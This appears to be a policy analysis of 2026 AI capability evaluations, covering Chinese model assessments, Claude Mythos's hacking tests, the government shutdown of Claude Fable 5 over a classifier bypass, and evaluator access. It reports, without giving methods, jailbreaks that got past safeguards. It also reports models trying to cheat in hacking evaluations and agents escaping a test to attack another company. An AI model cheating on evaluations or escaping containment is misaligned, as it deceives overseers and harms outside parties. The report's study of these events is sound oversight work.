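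Epoch's average of seven months broadly agrees with CAISI's trend lines, which put Chinese models roughly eight months behind. Epoch's four-month figure is harder to reconcile with CAISI's. It compares open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the two comparisons overlap heavily because the leading open models of early 2026 were Chinese.

Part of the difference may come from how each assessor counts the months between models. Companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely an older American model with exactly the same score as a new Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 lists three solutions: counting back to the leading American model that scored just above the Chinese one, counting back to the one that scored just below it, or comparing smooth lines drawn through each country's results.

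Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5. GPT-5, which scored slightly lower than Kimi at 150, was by then more than eight months old. Epoch also reports an average gap of eight index points between open and closed models. It finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months, not four. Four and eight months are probably the two ends of a plausible range, and the remaining disagreement is about which tasks should count.

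Artificial Analysis did not give V4 Pro's lag in months. Its *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) ranked V4 Pro second to Kimi K2.6 among open models, whereas CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Both statements can be true if CAISI had not yet evaluated Kimi K2.6. Changing the tests can also change a model's score. V4 Pro scored 52 points on Artificial Analysis' index in April but 45 on a later version, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*.

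### GLM-5.2

CAISI also changed its own tests. Its next full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on 8 July and covered an open model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, had released in June. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had ranked the model between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6.

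CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell from eight months to six in under two months, but a change in the tests may account for some of that drop. Between the two reports, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On the eight benchmarks used for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher than V4 Pro in hacking and within about two points of it on everything else. CAISI would have to run both models on the same full set of tests to find out how much the change mattered.

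The report was much less combative than the one from 2025. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, and reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried had worked on the model. It still found the model's safeguards mixed and noted that anyone who downloads an open model can remove them.

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 that month and also found it level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. The two institutes used different tasks, so their agreement is useful evidence, though CAISI ran its tests on software from the British institute. On longer simulated attacks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.5, a model seven months older than GLM-5.2, but treated this as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. The private security companies Semgrep and Graphistry had found GLM-5.2 competitive at detecting certain flaws and investigating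 incidents, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Those are skills defenders need, and a model can be good at them even if it lags at attacking.

The two governments then assessed a third Chinese model together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models. Reporting jointly keeps the two governments from publishing conflicting figures, but it also means the public gets one official opinion when it might have had two.

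### How good was Claude Mythos Preview at hacking?

Assessors had very unequal access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It said Mythos was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

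Anthropic had the fullest access to Mythos and the most obvious interest in calling it dangerous, since a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who said "smells overhyped to me" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model or see how much people had helped it.

UK AISI did have access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody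 was defending the simulated network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

Journalists disagreed about what a success against an undefended network implies. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* treated the result as a warning, while Quinn wrote that the jury was still out on whether Mythos was the threat Anthropic described. Both views had a basis in the institute's findings.

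*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested by UK AISI in May, finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The rise from three to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because a model with a fixed 45 per cent success rate would have about a one in four chance of finishing three or fewer attempts in ten, and about the same chance of finishing six or more.

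Much of the public argument arose because there were two versions of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the evidence in June and found that some evaluators had used an early version, about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Glasswing's members had a stronger one. People who said Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about the version in the tests they had read. UK AISI's first results apparently came from the early version too. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned of this kind of mismatch, but here it made the model look weaker than the one in use, and it could have arisen without anyone intending it.

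Epoch AI combined other people's scores on about fifteen hacking benchmarks rather than testing Mythos itself. It estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws rather than finds them. Some of the scores came from AI developers, and one from Anthropic's own benchmark contributed a good deal to the jump. The review was therefore not fully independent of the company it was checking.

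CAISI's later figures support Epoch's conclusion about exploiting flaws. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, Mythos scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, against 41 per cent for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's broader set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, with 71 per cent to 66. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute examined for cheating sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations. All such scores therefore need careful checking, because an assessor who misses a successful attempt will credit a model with a skill it may not have.

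Whether Mythos broke with the past depends on the trend it is compared with. Zvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that it did not, given the model's greater size and the time that had passed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate.

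Most of the evidence on finding flaws came from companies that used Mythos on their own software. According to Epoch, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers but said it had found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The company sells security products, so it gains when customers worry, but it also knows what a year of such testing involves. Across 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

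Those increases do not show that Mythos was better at finding flaws than older models. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for Glasswing, and people who search much harder will find more with almost any competent tool. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools. Curl's lead developer saw "no evidence" that Mythos went much further than the earlier tools.

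Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain and might lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. The curl result supports this less than it seems to, because others have searched that code so thoroughly that there may be little left for any model to find. A fairer test would give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same unexamined code, and count the real flaws each found. In June 2026, only Anthropic and the organisations it had given access to could have run this test.

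## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of powerful AI models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the signed order, gave officials 60 days to work out the details. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting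 requirement" for new models.

CAISI had no leading role in this plan. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*, officials reportedly told the centre a few days later to stop publishing its evaluations. But CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, so the instruction either did not last or did not cover foreign models.

### A launch without an objection

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, a successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 did not have the safeguards against hacking, and only organisations in Project Glasswing received it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, but with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. A jailbreak, meaning a way around the classifiers, might give users access to abilities that Anthropic had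 called too dangerous for general release.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for rewards and had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It also said that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing period. UK AISI's partial success is probably more informative, since failing to find a jailbreak does little to show that none exists, and a longer test might have got further.

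The US government had a chance to object to Fable's release. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that the Commerce Department and CAISI tested the model beforehand and that Anthropic was "not told not to deploy". That is weaker than approval, which no law required.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over Mythos Preview. The government had approved 111 organisations to receive the model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. According to the *Washington Post*,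 the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable that got past some of its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

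The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that it ever refused to fix anything. Both could be right. Nobody can train and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so an offer to fix the flaw later would have sounded to officials like a refusal.

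At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. The worldwide shutdown seems to have been intended. Transformer reports that Amodei told Lutnick the controls would mean "we can't have the model out", and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

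The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. The department regularly sends such letters to companies that export chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted people from every country. It also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model, since the user never sees the model's code or weights. Anthropic still complied within hours because the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

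### What the bypass showed

Officials thought the bypass was serious. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to the model with the company.

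Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but not whether they had found the flaw independently. If each had, the six companies' warnings would be strong evidence. If some were passing on what they had heard from Amazon, their calls added little to Amazon's own warning.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen the method identify only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. On 30 June, it gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adding that Fable had once written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to at least eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one. All of them produced the same demonstration.

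The comparison is good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable that an attacker could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have made Fable do. If the same prompts would also have worked on much harder tasks, it would not matter that weak models can do the easy ones. A more direct test would apply the bypass to hacking tasks that only Mythos 5 can do and count how often Fable completes them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities specific to Mythos, but its announcement describes no such test.

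Anthropic says Fable's classifiers have a wide safety margin and block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. By this account, the Amazon researchers got past the blocks on requests within the margin, but not on the dangerous ones. A wide margin makes it easier to find something that counts as a jailbreak, because getting an answer to a harmless request is a bypass only if the model normally blocks that request. Counting jailbreaks can therefore make a more cautious model look less safe.

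### The outside experts

Anthropic gave Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had helped the Defense Department set up its bug bounty programme. She told Axios that the administration's reaction was far out of proportion to the findings. In her view, the researchers had got Fable to do ordinary defensive work that security teams need from AI. She also argued that no fix could block such work without making the model less useful to defenders.

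Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks in future, Quinn reported.

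The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the signatories had probably not read Amazon's report, and many of them used such models at work and had just lost access to one. Their claim that the models were "not uniquely good" is also debatable. In CAISI's figures from July, the earlier Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into attacks, though slightly worse on a broader set of hacking tasks. Moussouris's opinion deserves more weight because she had read the findings, although Anthropic chose her.

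Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration cast her as a "radical Democrat". Even if true, this would have had little bearing on whether she had read a technical report correctly. The administration could have answered her by publishing the report, or an unclassified summary of what officials thought it showed.

### Amazon's interests

Amazon had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to harm it. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company, sold Anthropic's models through its cloud business, and was among the first members of Project Glasswing. An investor who reports a fault in its own investment stands to lose money, which is usually a reason to believe the report. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* notes that by early August Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment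 in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

These interests do not show whether Amazon was exaggerating. Jassy's remark about all leading models suggests he was not trying to single out Anthropic, but it comes from sources familiar with Amazon. It is also unclear in what capacity Amazon was testing the model. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on it, while Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security. If the government did ask, it was relying on a private assessor that had large financial stakes in the result and worked under no published rules.

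### What they disagreed about

Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about what Fable's answers implied. Both were apparently discussing the same report, and neither is known to have said that Amazon's researchers recorded the answers wrongly. Officials saw the first sign of weakness in the safeguards protecting the public from a dangerous model, while Anthropic saw a borderline request that the classifiers could have allowed.

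Anthropic and the government also disagreed about acceptable risk. Anthropic believed that no developer could make a model that resists every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the rest by monitoring. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. An official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. The government was therefore judging the model by what it could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was judging it by how much this particular failure had added to an attacker's abilities.

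Anthropic's standard would let a regulator act only after somebody had shown that a bypass gave real help to attackers, which might be too late. The officials' standard would keep every model of this class off the market for as long as jailbreaks exist. Even if the two sides had agreed on the probability of harm, the cost-loss rule would have given them different thresholds for withdrawing the model, because Anthropic would lose the sales.

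Anthropic had also made the officials' case easier to believe by telling the public for two months that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release without new safeguards. An official who accepted that warning had some reason to worry when Amazon reported a flaw in the safeguards, and would not have been reassured when Anthropic called the flaw minor.

Some of the officials' complaints were about the company rather than the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's response had been reckless and had damaged trust. A careless developer is a risk, because the developer has to respond to the next jailbreak. But better tests of Fable could not settle whether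 Anthropic was careless, because that accusation is based on private phone calls that the two sides describe differently.

### How the dispute ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and on Monday 15 June they met officials including Chris Fall, the head of CAISI. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model. Officials lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

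Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also raises more false alarms during routine programming, as Moussouris had predicted. Officials had not obtained safeguards that nobody could bypass. The 99 per cent figure applies only to a technique the company already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable would withstand a new one.

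They did obtain promises. Anthropic undertook to:

- give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, with its own staff working alongside the government's testers;
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and share the new safeguards so that they can test them;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
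- work towards a shared, voluntary testing standard for all leading developers.

It also proposed a scale with four criteria for judging how bad a jailbreak is, and was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
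| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

In June, the scale could have helped the two sides see where they differed by having them score each criterion, instead of arguing about whether Amazon had found a "real" jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the finding would have scored low on capability gain. Officials who believed it opened the model's full abilities would have scored it high on both capability gain and breadth. Somebody could then have tested which score was right.

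Anthropic's June proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5 and the overall score is their average. A well-known, easy trick that gives attackers only what free tools already give them might score 1 for capability gain and 5 on the other three, for an average of 4. An obscure trick that gives experts a serious new ability might score 5 for capability gain and 2, 3 and 1 on the others, for an average of 2.75. The harmless trick would then rank as more severe. To avoid this, the scale would have to make capability gain a precondition for a high overall score.

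Capability gain also falls as other models improve. UK AISI found that the best models with public weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. A jailbreak that scored high in June might therefore score low by December, even though it would help an attacker just as much. Scoring this way is reasonable for a company deciding which flaw to fix first, but it could mislead a government that wants to know whether the danger is growing.

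The scale also sets no score at which a government should withdraw a model, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The companies drafting it sell such models or invest in the firms that do.

### Whether anyone neutral ruled

No independent body publicly decided whether Fable was too dangerous. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members of Congress pressed him on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

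Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with what others reported about CAISI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results had little influence on the decision. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had alarmed senior officials, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

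That would be persuasive evidence in Anthropic's favour, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order and had no obvious reason to embarrass the department. But the public heard CAISI's opinion from Anthropic itself. CAISI may have attached conditions that Anthropic left out, or the NSA may have reached a different conclusion in secret. If CAISI had published even a one-page summary, outsiders would not have had to rely on Anthropic's account.

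On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order in a federal court in Washington. Its case concerned whether access to a model counts as an export and whether the order violated protections for information. A court could have been a neutral judge of those questions, but it could have struck the order down without deciding how dangerous Fable was. Similarly, the judge in the ACICS case sent that decision back without ruling on the accreditor's competence.

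The dispute ended in a deal between the government and Anthropic. The government never publicly said it had been wrong about the first version of Fable, and Anthropic never conceded that the flaw had been serious. Outsiders learned that the government could take a model offline in an evening, but they did not learn whether it had been right to do so in this case.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

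Later in June, before the controls on Fable were lifted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

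OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. The public launch followed on 9 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*. Testing before release is less disruptive than a recall because no hospital or business depends on the model yet. The OpenAI case suggests that the administration was applying its Mythos-level bar to more than one company, which is some evidence that it had not acted only out of dislike for Anthropic.

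Formally, OpenAI had received only a request, and the executive order had created no licensing system. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. After seeing Fable taken offline, a company could hardly treat a White House request as optional.

The public still learned little about what US government testers had found. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 lists several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Anthropic's document for Fable and Mythos shows the same pattern. Americans therefore had to rely mostly on UK AISI for a government assessment of these models.

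### The unpublished framework of August

The executive order's 60-day deadline for designing the voluntary review passed on 1 August without an announcement. On 4 August officials presented the finished framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish it, so outsiders knew about it only from leaks.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports the framework's main terms. The framework covered closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they had state-of-the-art abilities and posed a national security risk. A source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. A developer could submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and a mixed group of officials, rather than a single agency, would review it. During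 the review, the company's employees would have limited access to the model.

The limit on staff access was meant to keep a dangerous model secure, but John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that companies might respond by running earlier, less safe versions internally. This concern was pressing in August because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test in July and attacked another company.

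Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is sceptical of regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify its tests but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. UK AISI also keeps its test methods confidential, but a developer can learn which models a rule covers without learning the answers to any test. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and favours stronger rules, said that a rulebook can restrain companies only if outsiders know what it contains.

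Secrecy also makes it harder for the government to earn trust, because outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company or compare its warnings with what later happens. Smaller developers also worried that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed. A group of Democratic senators demanded access to the framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for it.

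The framework left out open models, which spared American developers such as Meta and Nvidia some delay. Chinese developers were unlikely to join any voluntary scheme. But advance review arguably matters most for open models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The government could take Fable offline because Anthropic ran it on computers that Anthropic controlled. On 12 August *WIRED* reported that the White House was planning to add open models to the framework once they matched the abilities of the leading closed models.

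## Evaluators inside the companies and government testers under political direction, autumn 2026

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Accounts differ on when it stopped. The reported instruction of early June cannot have ended all publication, because CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and later a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. It probably stopped publishing reports on foreign models later in the summer. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the centre was no longer publishing its research by early November.

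It had also lost two directors. The first took the job in April and lost it within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also been its acting director. In the autumn CAISI was renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, no more than Congress allowed its predecessor in 2024. That is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, although most of the leading developers are American.

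### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a milder version, saying CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

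A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. The Fable dispute supports this, since CAISI's own tests seem to have had little influence on the order, and decision-makers would find it harder to overlook testers who work nearby. ABC News reports that some supporters of the move also expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

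Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. In 2019 the Commerce Department pushed NOAA into criticising its own forecasters over Hurricane Dorian. The forecasters had already published their prediction, so anyone could see that they had been right. If CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders will have no original finding to compare with what officials later say.

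The supporters and the critics may both be right, since a finding from CAISSI may now carry more weight with the president's staff and less with everyone else.

### The hold on British testing

Most of what Americans knew about government tests of American models had come from UK AISI. In September the White House restricted that source too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the national cyber director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which went on sale on 22 September. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

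A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A government can reasonably expect to see a dangerous ability in a domestic product before a foreign government does, even a friendly one. But UK AISI had tested Fable before its June launch, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or the American review had been quick enough to leave the British time for their own tests.

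In September the American review lasted until the models were on sale, and CAISSI was not publishing its findings. The public therefore lost the second government's findings and did not get the American ones. The order of testing would matter little if the American review took a few days and both governments published. Anthropic has not cut its ties with the institute, and told a committee of the House of Commons in December that it looked forward to continuing to work with it.

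### What an evaluator gets to see

UK AISI can still test a model after launch, as any customer can. But the developer's safeguards may hide what the model could do without them, and usage limits may not allow enough attempts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an outside tester might receive before launch. It separates access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, and combines the first two into three access levels.

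| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it on chosen data | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see and change all of its internal workings | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

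Grey-box access is useful for measuring rare behaviours. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 500 times has a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never seeing it. A grey-box tester who knows which answer to look for can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, and so find the one-in-a-thousand figure without waiting for the answer to appear. A white-box tester can also alter the model's internal signals, which may bring out abilities that no request would reveal.

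The information covers training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Minimal information about safeguards, for example, is a list of them, while comprehensive information lets the tester examine the filters directly and look for gaps.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code does not define, and 20 working days is considered enough for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that practice fell well short of this. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR (2026) reports that it had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release that year. It had black-box access, meaning it could send the model requests and read its reasoning. It also received the model's scores on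 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and it based its assessment mainly on information from the company.

Giving evaluators more access also gives attackers more to steal. Charnock and colleagues warn that grey-box access can help someone work out a model's design, and that evaluators who visit several companies may carry one company's know-how to another. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two near misses. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on public models, and in May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the danger by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

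### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring evaluators inside their companies. They also signed a voluntary White House accord whose members pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Trump called this "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep their promises.

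Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | A separate agreed scope for each assessor, in a secure on-site environment |
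| Size | Six people | Apollo Research: six people for four months; Transluce: a six-week pilot |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

The categories of material Anthropic may redact include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Apollo Research negotiated a similar permission at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

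These rights are worth having because a reader who knows that an assessor never saw the training data can discount its reassurances about training. But an assessor can report only the limits it notices, and a narrow scope makes it harder to know what was left out.

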